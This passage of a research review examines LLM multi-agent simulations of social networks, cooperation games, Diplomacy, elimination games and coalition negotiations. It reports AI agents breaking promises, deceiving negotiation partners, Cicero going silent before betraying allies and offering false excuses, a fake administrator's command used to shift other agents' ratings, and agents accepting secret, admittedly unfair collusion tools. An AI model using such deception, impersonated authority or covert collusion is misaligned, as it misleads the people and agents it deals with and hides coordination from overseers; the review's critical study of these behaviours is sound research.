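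On GPT-5.2, agents in matched runs chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but they directed it at the same author in only 55.1 per cent of decisions. Some of that variation would occur between any two runs, but the format also changed the overall pattern. With the paragraph, the share of interactions between opinion groups rose by about 5 percentage points, and assortativity by opinion fell by 0.19.

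For comparison, making GPT-5.2 agents active more often raised assortativity by 0.07, and doubling the length of their memory or feed had no clear effect. The layout of the profile therefore mattered more than these three features of the simulated platform, which a researcher might want to study.

The paragraph also increased contact between groups, by a smaller amount, when the agents ran on Gemini, but reduced it by 7 points when they ran on DeepSeek. These figures count both friendly and hostile contact, so they don't show whether alliances formed or dissolved. They do show that changing the punctuation of the profiles can change a map of opinion blocs in such a network.

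### Mixing underlying models

Most simulations run every agent on the same model. This removes differences between models as a possible cause of coalitions, but it also makes the results hard to extend to settings where different companies' agents meet.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated model from role by rotation. They built 214 small social networks with roles copied from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and changed which model ran which role from one simulation to the next. The prompts never named the models. For each pair of models, they compared the share of comments going from one to the other with what random mixing would produce:

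excess engagement = observed share / expected share − 1

A score of 0.4 means 40 per cent more comments than expected, and a negative score means fewer.

Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted more comments than expected from agents on all five models in the study, with an average score of 0.39. Agents running on Mistral's Magistral Small got fewer than expected from agents on every model. When Roytburg and Ippolito held the rest of the network fixed, posts by agents with the same role drew an average of 11.5 comments on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral.

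Agents on gpt-oss-20b seem to have favoured each other mainly because the model's writing style draws replies from everyone, rather than out of group loyalty. They commented on each other 44 per cent more than expected and largely neglected agents on Magistral and GLM-4, so a network analysis might well identify them as a bloc. But agents on every other model also preferred gpt-oss-20b, and Magistral agents commented on each other 15 per cent less than expected.

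With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in comments per post and the role explained 8.6 per cent. With four models, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 per cent. Roytburg and Ippolito interpret this as a sign that the model's influence grows as more models are mixed. The choice of models may account for part of the increase. Every four-model run included both gpt-oss-20b and Magistral, the two models at the extremes of popularity, whereas only one of the ten possible pairs of the five models and three of the ten possible trios contain both. Including both would increase the variation between models, however many were in the network.

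Mixed groups also behave less uniformly in conversation. For *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) ran 208 group chats in which agents planned a fictional project, usually a food delivery app. The basic version used seven working models and an eighth that returned only error messages. The agents knew only their own nickname and those of the others. Two judge models coded 13,786 messages for behaviour such as small talk, taking the lead, agreeing and giving technical detail.

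Each agent's profile is the rate at which it showed each of five coded behaviours. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 when they have no behaviours in common.

| Condition | Average similarity of profiles |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral nicknames | 0.56 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Different models, real model names shown | 0.77 |
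| Different models, empty system prompt | 0.89 |

El Kandoussi attributes the variety in mixed groups to interaction, partly because agents showed almost none of these behaviours when they worked alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent working alone has nobody to greet, lead or agree with, so the behaviours would disappear even if each model had its own fixed social style. The comparison with uniform groups also relies on a single model, and agents running another model might differ more from each other.

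Agents that could see real model names, such as LLaMA 4 Maverick or GPT-OSS 120B, gave more technical detail, and led and agreed less. El Kandoussi found no sign that one model came to dominate. The names might have divided the group by company or model size, but the coding can't show this because it records how often an agent agreed, not with whom.

### How larger groups change a preference

Adding agents can change a result even when every agent has the same role and runs on the same model. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game in which randomly paired agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters and are never asked to bring the whole group to one word.

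Calling a model for every move would have been too expensive for large groups, so Flint and colleagues ran the simulations from stored probabilities. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. For each one, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word. Checks against direct calls to the models gave similar results.

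In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes created a new one and sometimes overturned an existing one. A single GPT-4o agent showed no preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups mostly settled on "African". Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

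The researchers measured each agent's neutrality before its first encounter, so a preference can still develop later. Once an agent's memory contains a mixture of both words, the model may favour one of them. Each choice influenced by that preference enters another agent's memory, which spreads the preference through the group.

Many outcomes in small groups depend on luck, because a word that gets ahead in the first few encounters soon fills every agent's memory. In large groups, early luck averages out and the word the model favours wins. The probability that GPT-4o agents settled on "African" was 0.60 with three agents, 0.72 with ten, 0.98 with a hundred and 1.00 with a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

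If a thousand agents reach the same result in every run, the finding is reproducible, but it may reflect a quirk of one model. When groups chose between the words "her" and "his", those running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although individual agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference.

### Cooperation among hundreds of agents

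Larger groups can also make cooperation harder to sustain. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all are. The researchers prompted for either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. Each model described a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program, so the researchers could run large groups without calling the model again.

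They then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant. Users tended to copy others who had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, with assistants playing in groups of 4 or 64. Welfare is 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent for the best.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
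|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some consist entirely of collective players, who do well together and attract imitators. If half the population is collective, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective players. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in a billion billion.

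The rules of the public-good game also affect the result. The program doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of 4 but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. Agents in larger groups therefore have more incentive not to contribute, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of group size itself.

Collective players could not form a coalition in the full sense, protecting themselves by helping only each other. They could not communicate, and after each round they learned only how many players had cooperated, so they could not choose partners or exclude cheats. The results are a reason for concern about large groups of anonymous agents, but they don't show whether agents that knew each other would form coalitions to protect themselves.

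### What agreement across a population leaves out

When all the agents in a naming game use the same word, their agreement isn't a coalition, but they could still form coalitions over other issues. For example, all six reservoir towns could call the reservoir "the lake" while Harrow, Calder and Moss voted together to cap Weir.

A failure to agree is also ambiguous, because it can happen without rival camps. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", Flint and colleagues show mathematically that general agreement on either word is unstable for this model, so any group that comes close to it drifts away again. This could happen with every agent switching back and forth between the two words.

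The overall rate of agreement would not reveal whether agents had split into camps. Suppose 24 agents meet in random pairs and belong to two firm camps of twelve, each with its own word. An agent meets a member of its own camp in 11 of 23 possible encounters, so 48 per cent of encounters end in a match. If there were no camps and every agent chose between the two words by tossing a coin, 50 per cent would match. To tell these situations apart, a researcher has to track whether each agent keeps to its word and which agents it matches with.

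A test for convergence can also miss a division, depending on which agents meet. Flint and colleagues count a population as having converged when at least 98 per cent of recent encounters end in a match. In their simulations any agent can meet any other, so a match rate that high indicates a single common word. If the two camps of twelve met only their own members, every encounter would end in a match and the population would pass the same test, even though each camp used a different word.

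## Games in which players need allies

The agents in the naming game had no reason to side with some players against others, but in Diplomacy and similar games a player without allies will usually lose. The program records every move, so researchers can compare what an agent promised with what it did next. Because the rules reward coalitions, the fact that agents form them is less informative than whom they choose as partners, whether they keep their promises and what makes a coalition break up.

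### Diplomacy and Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. Each centre a player holds can maintain one army or fleet, and a player wins by holding 18. Every turn begins with private talks, in which players can promise anything. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

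In Diplomacy, all units are equally strong, so an army can't drive another out of a province without help. If a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich, the attack fails. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, France has a strength of two against one and takes Munich. Italy gives up the chance to use its army elsewhere that turn and gains nothing directly in return.

Meta's Cicero, which reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022, combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program, and its developers trained it on records of human games. A later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy, not communication, according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025). Cicero's results are therefore weak evidence that language models are good at winning allies.

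Cicero had an unusual way of betraying allies, which was to go silent before attacking them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its messages generally had to match its plans, so when it planned to attack an ally, it drafted honest messages about the attack. A filter then rejected them all because sending them would harm Cicero's position, and the ally heard nothing. When Cicero had only made a move that would annoy a partner, it often apologised afterwards for not having seen the partner's message in time, and people often accepted the excuse. A count of broken promises could easily miss conduct like this.

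Players can also offer an alliance without words. Diplodocus, another Meta program, played a version of the game that forbids messages. In one game it repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together, left an opening, and lost heavily when Diplodocus attacked.

### General-purpose models at the board

Duffy and colleagues built a program that lets language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. It describes the board in text, including each unit's neighbours and the nearest enemy units, then passes on the agents' messages and checks their orders. In the standard test, one model plays France in 20 games against six agents running on Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn has three rounds of messages.

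After each round of talks, every agent rates its relationship with every other power as Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally, which the program scores from −2 to 2. The prompt supplies these labels, so an agent that rates Italy as an ally has only picked one of five permitted answers. Two powers often rate their relationship differently. GPT-4o rated more than 40 per cent of its relationships lower than the other power did, while for Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek the two ratings matched 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

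The researchers used this scale to measure persuasion. They set up a position in which all the other powers rated one country as an enemy, and told that country's agent to improve those ratings in a single round of talks. The agent had to use one of six methods, with 20 trials of each. Mistral-Small ran all the other powers' agents.

Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. The sixth method, a fake administrator's command to obey, succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts, compared with 11 per cent for lies, and shifted the ratings much further than any honest method. However, any move away from Enemy counted as a success, and the experiment ended before anyone gave orders, so an agent that changed its rating to Unfriendly might still have attacked.

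Good relations may also hold a player back. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even when it had a large army. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the agents couldn't exchange messages, but by only 0.65 when they could, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. Its lead may equally have shrunk because messaging helped Kimi-K2 more.

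### What counts as a broken promise

To measure reliability, the researchers had GPT-4o read France's messages in eight games for each of four models, pick out the promises and sort them into four types. A second copy of GPT-4o then checked France's next orders against those promises.

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support a unit or position |
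|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

All four models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to attack together or give support, but kept most promises of the other two types. Duffy and colleagues infer that models avoid commitments that would limit their freedom to act.

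A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. France can stay out of a conflict by sending its armies somewhere else, but a promise to support an Italian attack usually requires one exact order. An agent that forgot every promise would therefore produce much the same pattern. Researchers could test this by comparing how often France supports or attacks a neighbour when it has made a promise and when it has not.

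The harness also makes it hard to support another power. The standard prompt lists the orders an agent can give, including support for its own units, but leaves out support for another power's units. The agent has to work those orders out for itself, and the models made many errors even with simpler ones, so some of these "betrayals" may be failed attempts to help.

The judge's instructions also define promises broadly, counting phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements. If France made a suggestion and Italy ignored it, the judge could record a broken promise by France. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings reached a kappa of 0.5, which is only moderate agreement even though the model was being compared with itself. The check also doesn't show whether people would agree with the coding.

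*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models in six simple games in which each player announces an action and then makes one choice. Agents departed from their announcements in about 57 per cent of scenarios. The games are simple, so difficulty with the board can't explain this result. Most models usually gave no sign in their text that they were breaking a promise. The study tested every possible combination of announcements, including some that agents might never have made on their own, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary play.

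### Newer models, and people

Reliability was much higher in a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) ran 61 games with seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each playing a historical state with its own role description. Han kept 96 to 100 per cent of its promises of peace, and about 70 per cent of pairs of states formed cooperative ties in their messages.

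Han was the smallest and weakest state, and in the four main conditions 44 to 61 per cent of its orders were to hold its position. A player that rarely attacks will keep most promises of peace. Between 76 and 91 per cent of Han's messages proposed peace or an alliance, but only 2 to 5 per cent of its orders supported another state's unit, so its messages were a poor guide to how much it helped other states.

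Chan also varied the text that Han's agent had to reflect on before giving orders, and different states tended to win depending on the text. Yan won seven of eleven games when the text was a general reflection, while Qin won five of ten when it was a tarot reading. But each condition was a single series of games, and the agents carried memories from one game to the next. Chan acknowledges that differences between the series could account for some of the result.

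*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people in a simplified version of Risk for four players, each with a secret pair of regions to conquer. On each turn, a player can open one private negotiation and can also place troops on a rival's territory to help that rival. Forty people played 82 games, each with one person against three agents, and the researchers then replayed the same starting positions with agents only. The middle column averages six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and several weaker ones.

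| | People | Six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The agents promised troops to rivals about six times as often as people did. Like Isabella in Smallville, they seem inclined to agree to what others suggest. The paper's summary describes people as significantly less reliable partners than agents, but only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear. The difference between people and the six-model average could easily be chance.

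Gemini kept more agreements than the average agent but also deceived more often. Both are possible because an agent can keep its word about a border while hiding its plans for the rest of the map. The researchers detected deception by comparing messages with the agent's private reasoning, so they have no comparable figure for human players.

They also changed how one agent could negotiate, using 162 starting positions. Its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 per cent when it could not negotiate. When the prompt encouraged deception, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 per cent, and the win rate rose to 32.7 per cent. The agent still kept 62 per cent of its agreements, down from 71 per cent. These experiments show that alliances help a player win this game, but they can't show that agents form alliances on their own initiative, because the rules in the prompt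 include the instruction "Form alliances" and the tool for starting a conversation is called Collude.

Agents also differ from people in how they negotiate. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, took 1,000 exchanges from human games and had three small models write the next reply. A judge model then coded eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All three models shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance less than people did. In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres, and the link was strongest for discussing moves. But players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, and players in a strong position may have had more to discuss.

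Further training on messages from successful human players made the models' style more human. The agents wrote only single replies and did not continue the games, so the study does not show whether this style would have won them allies.

### Voting players out

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) is a game modelled on the television show Survivor. Seven agents play under random names, and each of the five elimination rounds has the same steps:

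1. In random order, each player picks another for a private conversation.
2. Each player makes a speech to the group about why it should stay.
3. Everyone votes in secret, and the player with the most votes goes out. The program breaks ties at random.
4. All the agents, including those already out, update their memories.

The last two players then make a final speech, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner. A player therefore needs allies to survive, but any allies it helps eliminate will later vote on whether it wins.

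Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 was the strongest, winning 68 of its 152 games (45 per cent). An average player would win one in seven.

Murphy's analysis of who votes for whom concerns the final jury. It uses only games in which the two finalists came from different companies, and estimates

chance of a vote = popularity of the finalist's provider + same-provider bonus

The first term accounts for some companies' models being popular with everyone. The bonus is how much more likely a finalist is to get a vote from a juror from its own company than from a juror from another company. It averaged 8.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 11.8). For OpenAI it was 15.7 points. The estimates for Google, xAI and Anthropic were 10.4, 7.5 and 3.7 points, none of which could be distinguished from zero. Murphy's margins of error account for the correlation between votes in the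 same game.

The bonus is not clear evidence of loyalty to a company, because the players' names did not reveal which company had made each model. Models from one company may write alike and value the same qualities in a speech. They may also have been allies earlier in the game, in which case the jurors were rewarding a partner. Murphy leaves to later research whether groups of models work together during the game.

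One published game shows a coalition forming and voting together. In the first round, a player called ZJLW proposed a pact to XTFR, and they agreed not to vote against each other. By the third round, XTFR had a similar agreement with PXBB. With five players left, all three voted against QSZX, which was enough to remove it. PXBB had just told the group that its agreements were "not a voting bloc", and each of the three explained its vote as a judgement of QSZX's speech. A judge model that relied on the players' own accounts could have missed the coalition.

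Other players' accounts were also unreliable. FDDZ, an ally of QSZX, wrote that the same three had voted against QSZX in the previous round, but ZJLW had said in its speech that it voted for someone else.

Two rounds later, only XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW remained. XTFR had agreements with both of the others, but players can't abstain or vote for themselves, so it had to vote against one of them. It chose ZJLW, its first ally, and then lost the final to PXBB. When three allies reach the last elimination vote, the rules force each of them to vote against an ally, so XTFR's vote isn't a sign of treachery.

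Lech Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* uses a similar design with eight players. Each round has one public statement per player, three short private exchanges between pairs, and a secret vote. The players rank each other as partners for the private exchanges, which directly records whom they prefer. Mazur also tracks a "buddy betrayal rate", which is how often a model betrays someone it has talked to in private. This measure can count a vote as a betrayal even when the agent had promised the other player nothing.

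Mazur's sample messages include many declarations of loyalty, such as "Our alliance is unbreakable." In others, agents planned votes against players who had already been eliminated, so some apparent betrayals may be the result of confusion. Because Mazur chose the messages for being entertaining, they do not show how common either behaviour was. The published rankings only cover models up to early 2025.

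### When the role assigns the coalition

In hidden-role games, the program assigns players to sides before anyone speaks. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses a typical version of Werewolf with two werewolves and five villagers, two of whom have special powers. At night, the werewolves choose a victim. By day, all the players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. Only the werewolves know who their allies are. Because the game assigns them to the same side, their alliance is not evidence that agents form coalitions on their own.

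Researchers can still observe how well agents serve their assigned side. *SocialGym* (2026) analysed votes from 270 games. Players on the village side voted for a werewolf 59 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 40 per cent by chance. Werewolves voted for their own partner 0 to 13 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random vote among five other players, so the weakest model protected its partner only a little better than chance. Some votes against a partner may have been deliberate, since a werewolf can look innocent by voting against a partner who is likely to be voted out anyway.

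Villagers have to decide whom to believe, so their trust is also informative. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, every player rates the others' reliability from 1 to 10 after each day. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation changes an observer's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. With such measures, a researcher can watch a majority form against one player, even though the teams are fixed.

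A variant in *Even More Deception* (2026) adds a villager who works against the village. This player's assigned goal conflicts with its official side, so an agent that trusts everyone on the village side will trust an opponent.

### Allies without a reward

These games can show how well agents recruit allies, coordinate with them and choose when to betray them, but not whether agents would form alliances if they gained nothing by it. Results from familiar games are also harder to interpret, because a model may recognise Diplomacy or Survivor from its training data and copy the way people play.

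The bluffing game Liar's Bar comes closer to testing whether agents choose to form alliances, because players can win without an ally. Four agents play cards face down and may lie about them, and only the next player can challenge a claim. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret tool to share with one other player, either a communication channel or hints, and told them this was unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98 per cent of the time.

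Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points did not change how the eight open models behaved. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the secret channel, but it accepted the hints 14 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. The scoring rules stayed in the prompt, so an ally was still useful.

The models may also have accepted the tool only because they tend to take what they are offered. The same ten models accepted fair tools, open to every player, 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both the unfair and the fair tools, but always accepted the secret channel when the offer didn't mention unfairness. An alliance also required the chosen partner to accept. GPT-4.1 often chose Claude, which refused, so only 30 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance.

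A direct test would keep the conversations but remove the benefit of having allies. In Agent Island, for example, the program could eliminate players by lottery and tell them so at the start. Agents that still made pacts, and gave something up to keep them, would show a tendency to form alliances that did not come from the game's rules.

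## Simulated parties and states

When agents play real parties or states, researchers can compare the agents' deals and alliances with what actually happened. A close match may mean that the simulation captures something about politics. It may also mean that the role descriptions, the rules or the model's training data already contained information about the real outcome.

### Training agents to be partisan

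*Digital Pantheon*, from Ghent University, simulates negotiations between the three parties that governed Flanders together after the 2019 election: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. Each party is represented by an agent, and the three agents negotiate a joint programme through a broker.

Models prompted to act as partisans tend to drift towards agreement, so besides using role descriptions, the researchers trained a separate version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, for each party. They split the party's manifesto into passages and had a model write questions that a citizen might ask about each passage, with two answers to each question. One answer gave the party's policy in its own voice ("we will"). The other argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position.

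Each party's model first learned to imitate the partisan answers. A second stage of training, direct preference optimisation, made those answers more likely and the alternatives less likely. During the talks, a search program also gave each agent up to five relevant passages from its party's manifesto. The researchers did not compare these agents with ones that were only prompted, leaving that to later work, so it is unclear how much the training changed the result.

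The talks covered 22 topics, with four rounds on each. The agents stated their demands and red lines and proposed compromises. The broker drafted an agreement and revised it after each round. The topics came from the real 2019 agreement, so the agents worked from the agenda the real parties had ended up with.

In Belgium, the largest party usually leads coalition talks. The simulation therefore used the trained model of N-VA, the largest party, as the broker and instructed it to act as a neutral and realistic mediator.

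### What the broker knew about power

The researchers also gave the broker each party's Banzhaf index, a well-known measure of voting power described in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014). It counts how often a party is critical, meaning that a coalition has a majority with the party but not without it. If party A has 50 of 100 seats, B has 30 and C has 20, and a majority takes 51, then A is critical in three coalitions (with B, with C and with both), while B and C are each critical in only one (with A alone).

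| Winning coalition | Seats | Critical parties |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | A and B |
| A and C | 70 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each. The index divides each party's count by the total of five, which gives A 60 per cent of the power and B and C 20 per cent each. B has 50 per cent more seats than C but no more power. In an example from *Neural Payoff Machines* (2022), parties with 49, 49 and 2 seats are equally powerful, because any two of them have a majority.

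In the 124-seat Flemish parliament, where a majority took 63 seats, N-VA had 35, CD&V 19 and Open Vld 16. The three parties had 70 seats together, but no two of them had more than 54, so their coalition needed all three. Counting only these three, each has a power index of one third. Across the whole parliament, N-VA has the highest index because it could form more majorities with other parties. Those parties had no agents in the talks, so N-VA's extra power could affect the talks only as a number in the broker's prompt.

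In early tests, a broker running on the untrained model favoured moderate parties even when it had the indices. A broker running on a party's trained model kept closer to the balance of power implied by the indices. The researchers therefore chose a broker partly by whether it reflected the power of strong parties, so N-VA's success in the talks is weak evidence about bargaining.

### Scoring who shaped the deal

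After the talks, a judge model traced each clause of the final agreement to the parties' opening positions and manifestos. The Coalition Influence Score gives a party 3 points for a clause that survived intact from its manifesto and 2 for one that was weakened. If a clause combines proposals from several parties, each party gets 1 point. Clauses that the judge can't trace to a manifesto score nothing.

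Suppose the housing chapter has two intact clauses from N-VA, a weakened one from CD&V, and one that combines ideas from CD&V and Open Vld. N-VA scores 6 points, CD&V 3 and Open Vld 1. The table shows each party's share of all points in three runs.

| Party | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Share of the three parties' seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 43.7% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
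| CD&V | 29.7% | 32.7% | 33.0% | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 26.6% | 30.2% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 22.9% |

The ranking was the same in all three runs, but that is not strong evidence for the order of the two smaller parties. If they were equally influential, there would still be a one-in-four chance of the same one coming out ahead every time. The gap between them may also depend on the weights. The judge named Open Vld most often in combined clauses, so raising the value of those clauses above 1 point would help it most. The researchers have not yet tested other weights.

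The score also gives a party no credit for blocking a proposal, because the proposal never reaches the final text. Blocking is a common form of influence, and a small party may join a government mainly to stop something. The score also gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on education.

### The match with the real agreement

The same judge model then compared every clause with the agreement the real parties signed in 2019. Across the three runs, it classified 9.9 per cent of the clauses as fully present in that agreement, 35.9 per cent as partly present and 54.2 per cent as absent. The table groups the clauses by origin.

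| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Combination of proposals | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Opening position, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Invented during the talks | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |

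Invented details account for much of the mismatch between the simulated and real agreements. One simulated clause promised 1.15 per cent of national product for education, a target with no basis in any manifesto or opening position. Education still had the best match, with three-quarters of its clauses at least partly present in the real agreement. Finance had the worst, at 28 per cent. Some clauses contradicted the real agreement, including one that would have strengthened Unia, Belgium's equality body, whose role the real government chose to wind down. The judge recorded contradictory clauses only as absent.

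Clauses with a source in the manifestos matched the real agreement better than clauses without one, which the researchers see as support for their method. But the same three parties negotiated the real agreement, starting from the same manifestos, so clauses copied from those manifestos at random would also match it to some extent, without any negotiation.

Data from six other countries suggest that the overlap between parties' manifestos and their coalition agreement can be large. Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, had GPT-4 check 18,759 manifesto statements from parties that went on to govern together. About 59 per cent were at least partly in the final agreement, ranging from 21 per cent for one Portuguese party to 78 per cent for Irish Labour. In *Digital Pantheon*, the figure for intact manifesto clauses is 53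 per cent. The comparison is rough because the countries, judge models and units of text differ. But *Digital Pantheon* needs a baseline of this kind before its match with reality can count as evidence in favour of its simulated negotiation.

### Fixed partners

The main limit of *Digital Pantheon* is that the researchers chose the three partners in advance, so the study can show who shapes a deal but not which coalition forms. To study coalition formation, researchers would need an agent for every party in parliament and would have to let any group with at least 63 seats sign an agreement. They could then count how often the real coalition formed.

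The earlier POLCA dataset, from 2024, had the same limit. It pairs parties that governed together, such as Fine Gael and Labour in Ireland after 2011. For each statement in a party's manifesto, two agents could support it, oppose it, reword it or offer a concession elsewhere, for up to three rounds. The aim was to predict whether the real coalition agreement included all, part or none of the statement.

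Moghimifar and colleagues scored the predictions from 0 to 100 with macro F1, which weights the three possible answers equally. Random guessing would score about 30. With GPT-3.5, their full method averaged 46.5 over the twelve parties, compared with 45.7 when they asked the model directly, with no negotiation. The negotiation therefore added almost nothing to the prediction, and even that small gain may have come from feedback on how closely the agents' results matched the real agreement, which only the full method provided.

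### Coalitions that can grow

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a process in which coalition membership changes. Each agent has an ideal text and starts alone. A mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise text. In the basic version, an agent accepts if the compromise is closer to its ideal than the status quo is, and the agents that accept form a new coalition around it. The process stops when one coalition has a majority.

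In their example with three agents, the ideal positions of A and B are 3 units apart, those of B and C are 2 apart, and those of A and C are 5 apart. The status quo is 9 units from A, 6 from B and 8 from C. The mediator offers B and C a text that is 1 unit from each of them. Both accept, forming a majority of the three agents.

A and B would also have accepted a text halfway between their ideals, and A and C would have accepted one halfway between theirs. The preferences therefore allow three majorities, and the mediator's first proposal determines which one forms. Agents compare a proposal only with the status quo, not with their current coalition, so an agent may leave a good compromise for a worse one. Briman and colleagues list a comparison with the current coalition as a possible extension.

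In the main simulations, GPT-3.5 only wrote the agents' ideal sentences about global warming and drafted the compromises. A program converted the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, calculated the distances between them and worked out the votes. No language model decided which coalition an agent joined. When the model drafted ten compromises and the program picked the closest to the target, a majority formed after about five proposals on average, compared with 7.5 for a single draft and 42 for random sentences. Briman and colleagues show that a model can speed up agreement by finding suitable wording.

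A complete simulation would combine the two approaches, with partisan agents that argue in their own words and choose their own partners. Its payoffs also must not determine those choices in advance. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the legislatures of seven countries and fixes each party's position on a bill beforehand. The payoffs of members elected from a party list depend only on that position and the size of the bill, so the payoff formula is enough to explain any bloc voting among them.

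The same study hides party names from the simulated voters, which makes it harder for a model to recall real results. But each voter's prompt includes the previous election's vote shares and the party that voter usually supports, and the researchers adjust these habits to fit the earlier result. Voters who only followed their habits would therefore produce a fairly realistic parliament.

### States without names

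Simulations of states can leave out real history. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), unnamed agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting, and any attack ended the game. Each of four models played 20 games in every condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
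|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65.0% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

The agents had no national history to recall, so these differences must have come from the number of players, knowing when the game would end, and the messages. All three effects agree with standard theories of international relations. However, the models were certainly trained on those theories, and agents that knew when the game would end gave the textbook argument for attacking early.

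Part of the increase in wars with three agents comes from having one more agent that might attack. If each agent attacked independently and as often as in the two-player game, adding a third would raise the share of wars from 65 to about 79 per cent. This is an upper estimate, because the two agents often attacked together, but it leaves much less of the increase to be explained by a special effect of three-way rivalry.

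An attack in this game has no target, so two agents can't join forces against the third. If agents could choose whom to attack and defend one another, the game would test alliances, and it still wouldn't need real names.

### A dispute inside an alliance

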